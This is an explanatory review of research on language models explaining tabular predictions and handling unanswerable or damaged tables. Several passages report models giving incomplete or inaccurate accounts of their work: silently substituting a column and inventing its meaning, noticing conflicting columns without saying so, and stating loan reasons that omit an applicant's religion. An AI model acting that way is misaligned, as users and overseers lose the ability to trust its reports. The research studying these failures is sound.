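Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question, which was about a feature's impact on "the classification task" and didn't mention high or low values. In one dataset the task was to predict bankruptcy, so a positive effect meant a higher probability of bankruptcy. If a model answered "positive" for a measure of profit, the answer may have reflected that profit is good for a company.

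AlMarri and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the models' stated reasons and their predictions to "lexical priors", the associations of words such as "profit" and "cash". Column names probably did shape the stated reasons. But the models predicted from the column names and values alone, with no training rows, so the same associations could have shaped the predictions too and can't by themselves explain the mismatch.

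SHAP values are an imperfect standard as well. Computing them involves replacing some features and keeping others, which can create impossible loans, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G5. The model's answers about these loans count as much as its answers about realistic ones. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to how a feature is encoded drastically altered such measurements. It also cites an experiment in which people who could see each feature's weight became worse at spotting a model's errors.

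### Stories written around SHAP values

Sometimes a standard program makes the prediction and a language model only turns the program's SHAP values into readable prose. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, examined such narratives for football awards, credit risk and students' exam results. In one example, a program predicts whether a team will win the man-of-the-match award. The team's two goals raised the predicted chance more than any other feature. The language model's narrative includes this fact and the further claim that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance.

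A reader can check the number of goals, the direction of the effect and its rank against the input. The added remark about performance is a sensible assumption, but the reader can't confirm it from the input.

The researchers had GPT-4o extract the features' directions, values and ranks from 60 narratives by each of four older models. The narratives gave the right direction for at least 96% of features and the right rank for at least 82%. At least 96% of the values they mentioned were correct. The researchers' own narratives gave the right direction about 97% of the time.

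Then they reversed every direction in the input, so that scoring goals appeared to hurt a team's chances. An accurate narrative would have reported the reversed effects, but the models restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of features, although their ordinary error rate was below 4%. In the students' data, the models most often restored the effect of past failures, which appeared in the altered input to help a student pass.

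The task was to report what the program had done, so even an absurd claim should not have been corrected. Suppose a coding error had taught a lender's program that missed payments make an applicant safer. A narrative that reversed the direction without saying so would hide the fault that an explanation most needs to reveal. Ma and colleagues created the same conflict by swapping column names, and a model's prior partly overrode the rows it was given.

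Ichmoukhamedov and his co-authors also tried to check the assumptions automatically using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy", for example, has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't reliably rise for the narratives with reversed effects, and for some models it fell. A language model that has to justify a false effect tends to generate a natural-sounding explanation, and perplexity measures only how natural the wording is.

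Newer systems correct most of the errors that a program can check. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a loop in which one model writes the narrative, another extracts the ranks, directions and values from it, and a simple program compares them with the input. The first model then uses the list of errors to revise the narrative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds cut the number of narratives containing an error by 90%. The loop doesn't test the narrative's assumptions. Some versions add another model, but it checks only whether the text is fluent and logically connected.

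Some additions are easy to identify because the program could not have used them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines narratives about predictions from programs trained without protected attributes, such as race or sex, so any mention of these attributes must come from the language model.

### A high score for clinical narratives

The most favourable result for such narratives comes from a medical system. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. A language model then wrote an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a curated list of clinical thresholds. Ordinary code prepared the sections on the patient's values and their effects, so that the language model had less room to invent things.

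A different language model rated these narratives, and a plain text version of the SHAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over 30 runs on the same patient's data.

| Quality | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the program's inputs and reasons | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Medical plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
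| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The narratives scored clearly higher on average, but faithfulness accounts for less than 1% of the gain. Readers may well find the narratives easier to use, which has some value in a hospital, but the ratings aren't evidence that they describe the prediction better than the SHAP values do. The judge's faithfulness score is also doubtful, since a plain listing of SHAP values should score close to 1 but scored lower. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that variation in the SHAP values between runs may explain part of the shortfall.

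No clinicians have rated the narratives yet, though the researchers plan to ask some to do so. They report that the language model added information from outside its input despite explicit rules against it. A smaller model they tried sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed the patient was receiving neither.

### Training a model to follow a decision tree

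Another approach is to train the language model so that its reasons and its prediction come from the same steps. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a decision tree, which sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is older than 26.5. Each row follows one path through the tests to a prediction. For the rows that the tree predicted correctly, they gave GPT-4.1 the data, the answer and the path, and had it write reasoning that followed the path. They then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to produce both the reasoning and the answer.

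They checked each reasoning step for three kinds of error on five medical and financial datasets. The invented examples below involve an applicant who earns 4,000 a month, in a table with no savings column.

| Error | Example | Share of steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | "Her savings are low" | 0% |
| Wrong value | "Her income is 6,000" | 0% |
| False comparison | "Her income of 4,000 is above 5,000" | 0.2% to 1.8% |

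These rates are very low, but none of the three checks covers the medical or financial claims. The paper's illustration, a diabetes prediction, contains the test "BMI > 9.625". A healthy adult's BMI, which relates weight to height, is at least 18.5. No real BMI in this dataset is below 18, but missing ones appear as 0, like the missing insulin values described earlier, so the test probably separates missing measurements from real ones. A model might write, "The patient's BMI of 31 is above 9.625, which indicates excess weight." This sentence would pass all three checks because the column exists, the value is correct and 31 is greater than 9.625, but a BMI above 9.625 is not evidence of excess weight.

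Yi and colleagues also tested whether the model's stated reasons matched what drove its predictions. They replaced up to four features with "unknown" and had the model predict again. Accuracy fell sharply when they hid features mentioned in the model's reasoning, but barely changed when they hid unmentioned ones. This suggests that the model used the features it named. But the training data included rows in which only unmentioned features were "unknown", so part of the difference arose because the model was trained to predict without those features and not without the mentioned ones.

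The method's accuracy seems to come from the unchecked claims. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Feature A" and forbade any explanation of meaning, the trained model did about as well as the decision tree. With meaningful names and explanations, it did better, by 9 percentage points on the diabetes data in its full version. The information GPT-4.1 added was evidently useful overall, though some of it may be false, like the reasons behind some of CAAFE's features.

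### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation that correctly describes a model's decision should help a reader predict the model's decisions in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a row, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for another row from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

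The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of error that an explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of rows from seven datasets.

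The gain can't reach 100% for a model whose answers vary by chance. For Qwen3-32B, knowing the most likely answer to every question would give a gain of 78%, but the model's explanations gave a gain of 36%, so chance accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The measure doesn't test whether a reason is true of the data. If a model's stated reason is that wedding loans are risky, and it rates them less likely to be repaid, it would score well even if the lender's records showed that they were safer than other loans.

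Explanations from other models helped almost as much as a model's own. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Another model's explanation therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, presumably because different models have learned similar things about heart disease and income. The remaining difference is small but appeared in all five families, and the researchers take it as evidence that a model has some access to its own reasons that other models lack.

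In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, from a dataset of moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would avoid "taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

### What the critics found

Mayne also led an earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which had a less favourable result. The researchers asked seven models how a row would have to change for their prediction to change. Each row had two to four features and concerned a person's income, a house price or heart disease. The researchers knew the smallest change that would alter each model's prediction because they had its predictions for every possible combination of values.

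Without further instructions, the models nearly always proposed a change that reversed their prediction, but the change was usually far larger than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. This shows only that the model associates large houses with high prices. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly proposed changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of proposals that reversed the prediction dropped from 97% to 36%.

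These results are consistent with the positive ones if the models can state which features matter and in which direction, but not the values at which the prediction changes. Knowing the direction is often enough to guess the answer for a similar row. But an applicant who asks how much debt to pay off before the model would approve a loan needs to know the exact value, and the model's answer would probably be wrong.

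A more serious objection is that explanations can leave out influences on a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) created pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that changed decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In one pair, an added sentence gave the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other, although the finances were the same. It justified the rejection with the debt-to-income ratio, but in the approval it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio.

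The model answered each version only once, so chance could explain this reversal. The average over 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed.

An influence of this size would hardly affect the normalised gain, because most applicants would get the same decision whatever their religion. A lender could therefore predict most of the model's decisions from the explanations and still lack good evidence that religion played no part in them.

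## Does a model notice when the table does not support an answer?

Suppose someone asks a model for the average PT of the surgery patients in the invented hospital extract. The two surgery patients' values are 10.6 and 11.5, so the answer is 11.05. If the table had no ward column, nobody could tell which patients those were, and a careful analyst would ask for the column. A program could still average all four patients and return 11.0, which looks just as credible.

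In August 2026, Shi and colleagues tested whether models stop instead of answering when a table does not support an answer. Their benchmark, *TrustDABench*, also tests whether models can still find an answer the table does support when only its appearance has changed.

### A path from the question to the answer

The researchers trust an analysis only if evidence in the files supports every step from the question to the answer. Each step has two conditions, F and R. F is 1 if the table contains accurate, sufficient and consistent evidence for the step, and R is 1 if the model can use that evidence correctly. Otherwise they are 0. The model can reach a supported answer only if

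F₁ × R₁ × F₂ × R₂ × … = 1

so a single 0 breaks the path. In the hospital example, the first step picks out the surgery patients, the second reads their PT values and the third averages them. Removing the ward column sets F₁ to 0, and skill at averaging can't make up for that.

Shi and colleagues started with questions that had known answers from AIDABench-QA and DABench, two collections about spreadsheets and CSV files. Seven kinds of change to these tasks set at least one F to 0, and the model should then refuse or ask for clarification. Twelve other kinds leave every F at 1, so the answer should stay the same. Language models chose, made and checked the changes. Ten experts then voted on the results, and about 86% of the changed tasks were kept. The final benchmark has 1,205 unanswerable tasks and 1,135 answerable ones.

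### Seven ways to break the path

The table illustrates the seven changes with hospital data. Its last column shows how often the eight models in the study failed to give a valid refusal on AIDABench-QA, calculated from the paper's breakdown of 3,695 such failures.

| Change | Example | Tasks | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | A second file with the patients' wards is gone | 32 | 65% |
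| Missing column | The ward column is gone | 175 | 72% |
| Missing values | A surgery patient's PT is blank | 109 | 78% |
| Missing evidence for a later step | A program can rank the wards by PT, but the column with their head doctors is gone | 60 | 79% |
| Missing structure | Someone merged the monthly sheets into one that has no month column | 16 | 95% |
| Same name on two columns | The stay_days column is also headed "PT" | 92 | 98% |
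| Conflicting values | One blood test has two results, 10.6 and 16.0 | 78 | 99% |

The models refused to answer fairly often when a file or column was missing, but almost never when two columns had the same name. A likely reason is that code usually fails with an error message if it refers to a missing column, but runs without one if two columns share the name. With two PT columns, the surgery patients' average is either 11.05 or 13, and the software reports the average of whichever column the model picked.

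### How often models refuse

A language model graded each final answer. To score 1 as a full refusal, an answer must decline or ask for clarification, give the right reason and contain no concrete result. A partial refusal, which recognises the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute answer, scores 0.5. Everything else scores 0. If a model fully refuses one of ten unanswerable tasks and partially refuses two, its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.2.

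All eight models could run code. These are their results in percent, averaged over the two collections.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
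| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

GPT-5.5 was clearly the best, scoring 24.21%, but gave no valid refusal on about two thirds of the tasks. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the newest models may score higher.

The models scored 16.49% on average when evidence was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. A partial refusal earns half a point, so fewer than 1% of the answers to the conflict tasks acknowledged the problem, even partially.

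Some models noticed a conflict while working but left it out of the answer. In one task, the researchers named two columns of a staff evaluation "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the first one, which its software had loaded as "Total Score". The software had loaded the other as "Total Score.1" only because it came second in the file. GPT-5.5 reported that 58.48% of the staff were high performers, whereas the other column would have given 69.79%.

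In about three quarters of the failures on AIDABench-QA, the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating any problem. The other failures include empty responses and analyses that ran out of steps, so a score of 0 doesn't always mean that the model gave a misleading answer.

Silent errors are also common when nobody has tampered with the files. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports an audit of failed runs on three data-analysis benchmarks. Silent errors appeared in 41.8% of the substantive answers from DS-STAR, an existing system, and in 28.1% of those from a new system that checks data and results as it works.

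### A substitute for the missing column

In one published transcript, a model was given a workbook of site statistics and asked for each business unit's task completion rate, defined as completed tasks divided by the target. The researchers had removed the column that contained the target, "Required-to-check Count".

DeepSeek-V4-Pro calculated completion rates by dividing the number of completed tasks by "Submitted Count", which it glossed in its reasoning as "submitted/target". It invented the meaning "target" for that column. Its ranking of the business units began with 100.00%, 100.00%, 97.85% and 94.87%. A unit with 100 required checks, 50 submissions and 50 completed tasks has a completion rate of 50%, but this calculation gives 100%.

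The task may have been answerable, though, because the workbook still contained each site's completion rate. If that rate was completed tasks divided by required tasks, an analyst could have reconstructed the missing column, at least approximately. For example, a site with 40 completed tasks and a rate of 80% would have had 50 required tasks. The benchmark's rules exclude tasks with such workarounds, but the checks may have missed this one.

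Other substitutions changed the question more obviously. One personnel workbook had a separate sheet for each month from January to October, listing who was employed that month. The researchers merged these into one sheet without a month column. When asked which shops had the oldest staff each month, GPT-5.5 used the month in which each employee was hired, and produced a table running from July 2017 to October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro replaced a missing total score with the average of four partial scores, on the grounds that the two scales matched. That is plausible, but the total could just as well have been a weighted average.

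### Is the score fair?

Analysts who find a gap often state an assumption, give a result and let the client object. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a legitimate reply to a vague question. In its example, a user asks how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets, without defining "low-budget". An assistant can ask for the threshold, or choose one and say so. When the evidence is insufficient, *TrustDABench* would give the second kind of reply at most half a point, even if the user could quickly correct the assumption.

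Scores would still be low if partial refusals earned full points instead of half. GPT-5.5 would score 32%, and every other model would score below 19%. Most of the failing answers did not state any assumption.

A stronger objection is that some of the answers marked as failures were probably right. In another personnel file, the researchers renamed the column "Years Since Joining" to "Your Age", so that two columns had the same name. Qwen3.7-Max used the first, the original age column, and counted 846 people under 30 and 1,935 aged 50 or over, out of 6,683. Those counts are believable for ages but not for years of service, because hardly anyone has worked for the same employer for 50 years. The values therefore support the model's choice, even though the column names no longer do. The model should still have mentioned the duplicate name, because a reader who opened the file would not know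 which column it had used.

The refusal score also doesn't penalize excessive caution. A model that refused every task with a suitable reason would be useless but would score 100% on the unanswerable half of the benchmark. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 pairs contains one task that the model should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should not, for example because a file's metadata gives the year as 2024 while an official registry gives 2025. A model earns credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses between acting and refusing at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

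Most of these tasks involve things like cancelling flights and sending emails, rather than tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, but it came seventh of eight in the test by Shi and colleagues. The two studies differ in their tools and grading, but the contrast suggests that a model that correctly holds off on cancelling a flight may still go on calculating when it should stop. Stopping also matters more before a cancellation, because the user may not be able to get the seat back, whereas they can discard a questionable average.

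For data analysis, the share of answers that disclose the problem is probably a fairer measure than the official score. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether the model asks for the right information and whether it then solves the task.

### Does the answer mention the gap?

In an older study, *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) removed one value that a question depended on and checked whether the answer mentioned that it was missing. They tested small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two open models from 2024. The models mentioned the missing value in 57% to 60% of answers that looked up a single entry, 51% of those that calculated an average and 44% of those that calculated a sum. They mentioned duplicate rows in only 6% to 27% of answers.

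The study's accuracy figures are harder to interpret because its reference answers effectively count a missing value as 0. If patient 104's PT were blank, most analysts would average the other three values and get 10.8. Counting the blank as 0 gives a misleading 8.1. A model that handled the blank sensibly could therefore be marked wrong. The prompt also told the models that each question had only one correct answer, which gave them little reason to mention a complication.

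These small models acknowledged missing values more often than the much newer models in *TrustDABench*, which fully or partially refused about 22% of such tasks on AIDABench-QA. This doesn't mean that models have become worse, because the tests differed. Wolff and Hulsebos counted any mention of the missing values, and they put short tables directly in the prompt, where a blank is visible. The newer models used code to analyze files, and standard functions for averages skip blanks without a warning.

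In one transcript, Gemini 3 Pro averaged the transaction counts of 21 suppliers but the transaction amounts of only 20, because one amount was blank. It reported both averages without mentioning the blank. The question was about "records with transaction data", so leaving out the blank was arguably correct, but mentioning it would have let the user decide.

### Twelve changes that should not matter

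The evidence is intact in the other half of the benchmark, so a model that stopped at every irregularity would fail that half. Shi and colleagues sort these twelve changes into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shuffled rows; shuffled columns; a synonym in place of a column name; an extra column with a similar name but a different meaning |
| 1 | Values in another format, such as "50%" for 0.5; values in another unit, with a new label |
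| 2 | A table turned from wide to long or back; one file split into linked files; a single row of column names turned into several levels; records moved to other sheets |
| 3 | Two to five extra columns that are related to the topic but irrelevant; extra rows marked as totals, samples or tests |

The score is the share of previously solved tasks that a model gets wrong after a change, so lower is better. For example, if a model solves 50 questions, each with two changed versions, and fails 9 of those 100 versions, its score is 9%. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 9.10%. GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, came sixth with 13.23%, and the small Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 36.99%. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, because a model can solve a question once and get it wrong the next time with the same file.

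Extra rows hurt every model's performance the most. For example, if the hospital's table ended with a row marked "test record" and a PT of 99, a model would have to leave that row out of the average, but code that averages the whole column would include it. Moving records to other sheets was the second most harmful change for seven of the eight models. Shuffling rows or columns did little harm.

### Errors that a reader could repair

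Many real tables contain errors that a careful reader can correct before answering. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, made 506 tasks with such errors from 316 clean tables. In one example, a patient's systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic, which is impossible because systolic pressure is the peak during a heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the minimum between beats. To notice the error, a model has to connect the two column names with medical knowledge. Other distortions replace a 5 with an S, swap decimal points and commas, or shift a column down so that its values are in the wrong rows.

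The next table gives the models' accuracy in percent when they received the input table as text and could run code. The warning was that the input table might contain distortions.

| Model | Clean tables | Distorted tables | Distorted tables, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

The warning recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss and almost two thirds of Claude's, so the models could repair many of the errors but often did so only when warned. Shifted columns remained difficult, and Claude answered only 57% of those questions correctly even with the warning. Each value in a shifted column can be normal, so knowledge of blood pressure doesn't help much, and the model has to detect that the whole column is misaligned.

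Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already found with *RADAR*, a benchmark from Google, that warning models about errors in a table isn't enough to make them handle those errors correctly. Experts wrote 53 questions about real tables, along with programs that damage up to 10% of the rows. The correct response is to restore a damaged value from other columns, such as a body mass index from height and weight, or to leave out the row if the value can't be restored. The prompt warned the models about all five kinds of error. These are the results in percent for three models that could run code, all of which now have successors.

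| Model | Clean | Missing values | Bad values | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |

All three models had the most trouble with contradictions between cells, such as a journey that ends before it starts. Each cell in such a contradiction looks normal on its own, as in the conflict tasks of Shi and colleagues. The models also tended to apply generic cleaning routines. When using code, o4-mini was right on 67.6% of tasks that required it to drop rows but 44.8% of those that required it to work out a value.

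The two benchmarks can require opposite responses to similar errors. In one *TrustDABench* task, carbon dioxide readings rise by roughly 70 parts per million each minute, and the last timestamp appears twice, with a reading of 1,520 in one row and 900 in the other. *TrustDABench* requires the model to refuse. But a drop of 620 within a second is hardly credible, and under the rules of *RADAR* a model could be right to exclude the lower reading as an outlier. GLM-5.2 noticed a duplicate, checked that all the readings were numbers, and included both rows in its calculation.

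### Finding an error and dealing with it

A model can give a wrong answer about a damaged table because it failed to detect the error in the table, or because it detected the error and handled it badly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, from October 2026, separates these two causes using 154 tasks from *RADAR* and three newer models, Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini. The researchers gave the models the damaged table, the same table with every relevant error marked, or a version that people had already repaired.

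Marking the errors made little difference. When the models used code, their accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. The marks identified exactly which values were wrong, and the models had instructions to correct them or exclude the rows, but they often still answered incorrectly. The marks may have caused some of the wrong answers, since a number wrapped in an error label becomes text that the code has to clean. Even so, the low scores on *RADAR* can't be due only to errors that the models overlooked.

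The models also overlooked errors. In a separate test on 60 of the tasks, the researchers asked them to list the rows with relevant errors and moved those rows around without changing the answer. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows in 43.9% of cases when they were at the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were at the bottom. The other two models also did better when the rows were at the bottom, by about 12 percentage points. All three missed more when the faulty rows were spread out. Sorting a hospital's patient table by age instead of admission date could therefore change which errors a model notices.

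## What makes an interpretation better supported?

A claim about a column is better supported once someone has checked it against evidence that could have shown it was false. Analysts can use six kinds of evidence, and each exposes different errors. The examples below are invented and concern the PT column in the hospital extract.

| Support | A false claim it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
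| Data dictionary | "PT is the Priority Triage score" | A mistake in the dictionary |
| Outside knowledge, such as a medical reference | "A PT of 11.5 seconds is dangerously long" | Anything peculiar to this hospital |
| Summary of the values | "PT is 1 for part-time staff and 0 for others" | A wrong meaning with the same range |
| Check run as code | "PT rises with length of stay" | A wrong meaning that predicts the same pattern |
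| Citation of rows and columns | "Patient 103 has a PT of 12.1" | A false reason attached to a correct number |
| Review by someone who knows the data | "The hospital measured PT at discharge" | Whatever the reviewer doesn't know or doesn't read closely |

Citations take the least effort to add. DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided by "Submitted Count" because the target column was missing, and a note beside the result naming "Submitted Count" would have let the reader spot the substitution. But a citation supports only the number. A model that writes "Patient 103 has a PT of 9.8 because of a vitamin K supplement" can cite the right cell and still have no evidence for the supplement.

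### Rules tested against the values

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, September 2025) presents a system that combines several of these supports. Ordinary software first sets aside rows that look unusual. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, then describes the columns and proposes rules, for example that the "state" column in a table of beers must contain a two-letter US code.

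The model then receives each rule again, with a profile of the column (its type, number of distinct values, minimum and maximum) and short lists of values from normal and unusual rows. It gives the rule one of seven labels. A rule that conflicts with the data is "incorrect_fixable" if the model can repair it and "incorrect_not_fixable" if it can't. The other labels are "correct", "incomplete", "irrelevant", "redundant" and "unimplementable", which is for rules that need outside data the system lacks. After two more filters, a second model turns the remaining rules into Python code, which checks every row.

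The researchers damaged ten clean tables at three levels of severity and compared the system with eight other error detectors. They used F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged cells that were errors, and equals 1 if both are perfect. The system had the best F1 in 25 of the 30 tests, including one tie, according to the paper's table, though the text gives 26. Its scores ranged from 0.29 on tax records to 0.97 on a table of scientific articles.

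A profile is useful evidence only if most of the rows it is computed from are sound. Setting aside unusual rows improved F1 in 28 of 30 tests. On the most heavily damaged table of soil measurements, F1 was 0.80 with this step and 0.04 without it.

These scores are little help in judging whether the model understood the columns, because the inserted errors were typing mistakes, missing values, swapped cells and random noise. Akella and colleagues also don't report how many rules received each label, so we can't tell how often the profile exposed a bad rule. The labels are the model's own judgments, and some bad rules got through. For example, one rule printed in the paper is for a breast cancer table that grades properties of cells from 1 to 10. The rule omits 2 and 4 from the allowed grades for cell size, so it would flag valid grades as errors.

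Another rule requires the grade for cell shape to be at least as high as the grade for clump thickness. There is no medical reason for this, and most of the benign samples in the public copy of the table break the rule. The profile couldn't expose the mistake because it describes each column separately, and both columns run from 1 to 10. Counting how many normal rows break the rule would have exposed it. The system runs each piece of code on a few rows, but only to check for error messages.

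Choosing between interpretations of a column often requires knowledge from outside the table. For the alcohol content of beers, the model wrote one rule that required a fraction between 0 and 1 and another that required a percentage between 0 and 100. A value of 0.050 satisfies both, so the numbers alone don't justify choosing one rule over the other. The model correctly dropped the percentage rule. Ordinary beer contains about 5% alcohol, and reading the values as percentages would make every beer in the table practically alcohol-free.

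The system doesn't test the column descriptions it derives the rules from. For a table of hourly bicycle rentals, it described "casual" as a type of customer and "atemp" as the morning temperature. According to the dataset's public documentation, "casual" is the number of unregistered customers and "atemp" is how warm it felt. Two short checks would have refuted the model's descriptions without any documentation. "Casual" and "registered" add up to the total count in every row, which wouldn't make sense if "casual" were a type of customer. A morning temperature should stay the same for all 24 hours of a day, but "atemp" changes from hour to hour.

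### Knowledge from outside the table

Some interpretations depend on facts that no column contains. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, November 2025) illustrates this with two failures by an earlier system, AgentPoirot. When AgentPoirot analysed regional sales without outside context, it found a sharp drop in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variance, but the drop coincided with the Spring Festival, when many businesses close. In the other case, it treated a marketing campaign's low conversion rate as a problem, although the company had designed the campaign to build its brand over the long term. The paper doesn't report how often such failures occur.

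The researchers' own system, DataSage, first has a language model judge whether an analysis needs outside information. If it does, the model writes three web searches, and another step condenses the results into background for the analysis. The researchers compared four versions, all using GPT-4o, on 100 business datasets. Another model scored how closely the findings and the final summary matched reference answers, from 0 to 1.

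| Source of background knowledge | Findings | Summary | Tasks with a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.332 | 0.398 | 0% |
| The model writes down what it knows | 0.337 | 0.399 | 0% |
| Web search when judged necessary | 0.353 | 0.406 | 24% |
| Web search every time | 0.356 | 0.408 | 100% |

Searching when necessary raised the score for findings by only 0.021 and the score for summaries by only 0.008, and both scores remain low. DataSage as a whole beat AgentPoirot by 7.5% on findings and 13.9% on summaries, but it also chooses questions and writes code differently. AgentPoirot probably failed because nothing prompted it to consider holidays, not because it lacked information about the Spring Festival, which GPT-4o certainly has.

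Even the better explanation of the sales drop needs a test. The festival follows the lunar calendar and fell on 1 February in 2022, 22 January in 2023 and 10 February in 2024. If the drop moved with these dates, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. If sales fell in early February every year, another cause would be more likely.

Web search could not have corrected the mistake about the campaign, because a company's reasons for running one are rarely on the web. Web search also doesn't stop a system from over-interpreting the table. In one example that Liu and colleagues present as a strength, DataSage inferred from the overlap of the states "Resolved" and "Closed" in 12 or 13 months that IT staff often reopened support tickets. But in many support systems, staff first mark a ticket as resolved and close it later, so both states would appear in most months even if nobody reopened a ticket.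 Someone from the support team would probably notice this immediately. The paper advises users to treat the system's findings as preliminary and have experts check them where necessary.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Commercial products also rely on human review. Unity Catalog, the catalogue in Databricks' data platform, can write a description for every column in a table. According to Databricks' *Add AI-generated comments to Unity Catalog objects*, the language model works from metadata such as the table's structure and column names. The company warns that AI models are not always accurate and that comments "must be reviewed prior to saving". It also tells customers not to rely on the model to identify columns with personal data. Databricks tested the model on hundreds of simulated samples to verify that it avoids harmful or inappropriate descriptions, but gives no figure for accuracy.

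For many columns, such as "birth_date", the name is enough to support an interpretation. For the rest, a reviewer who sees only the name and the proposed description has no more evidence than the model had. The reviewer could easily accept "prothrombin time in seconds" for "PT" because it looks right. To check the description, the reviewer needs the values, the documentation or someone who knows how the data were produced.

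A mistake in a column comment that passes review can mislead people who can't check it against the data. Databricks lets users with a browsing permission read the comments without access to the table's contents, so a comment may be their only evidence of what a column holds.

### A code table that was wrong for 25 years

Even documentation can be wrong about what a column means. The German credit data, used in many studies, describe 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) supplied the usual code table. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report correcting it, and the repository's *South German Credit* (2019) describes the old coding information as having "severe errors".

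The first column records the state of the customer's checking account. The next table compares the old and corrected meanings of its four codes and gives the share of customers with each code in the public file who repaid as agreed.

| Code | Old meaning | Corrected meaning | Customers | Repaid as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | Overdrawn | No checking account | 274 | 51% |
| A12 | 0 to under 200 marks | Overdrawn | 269 | 61% |
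| A13 | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 0 to under 200 marks | 63 | 78% |
| A14 | No checking account | At least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 394 | 88% |

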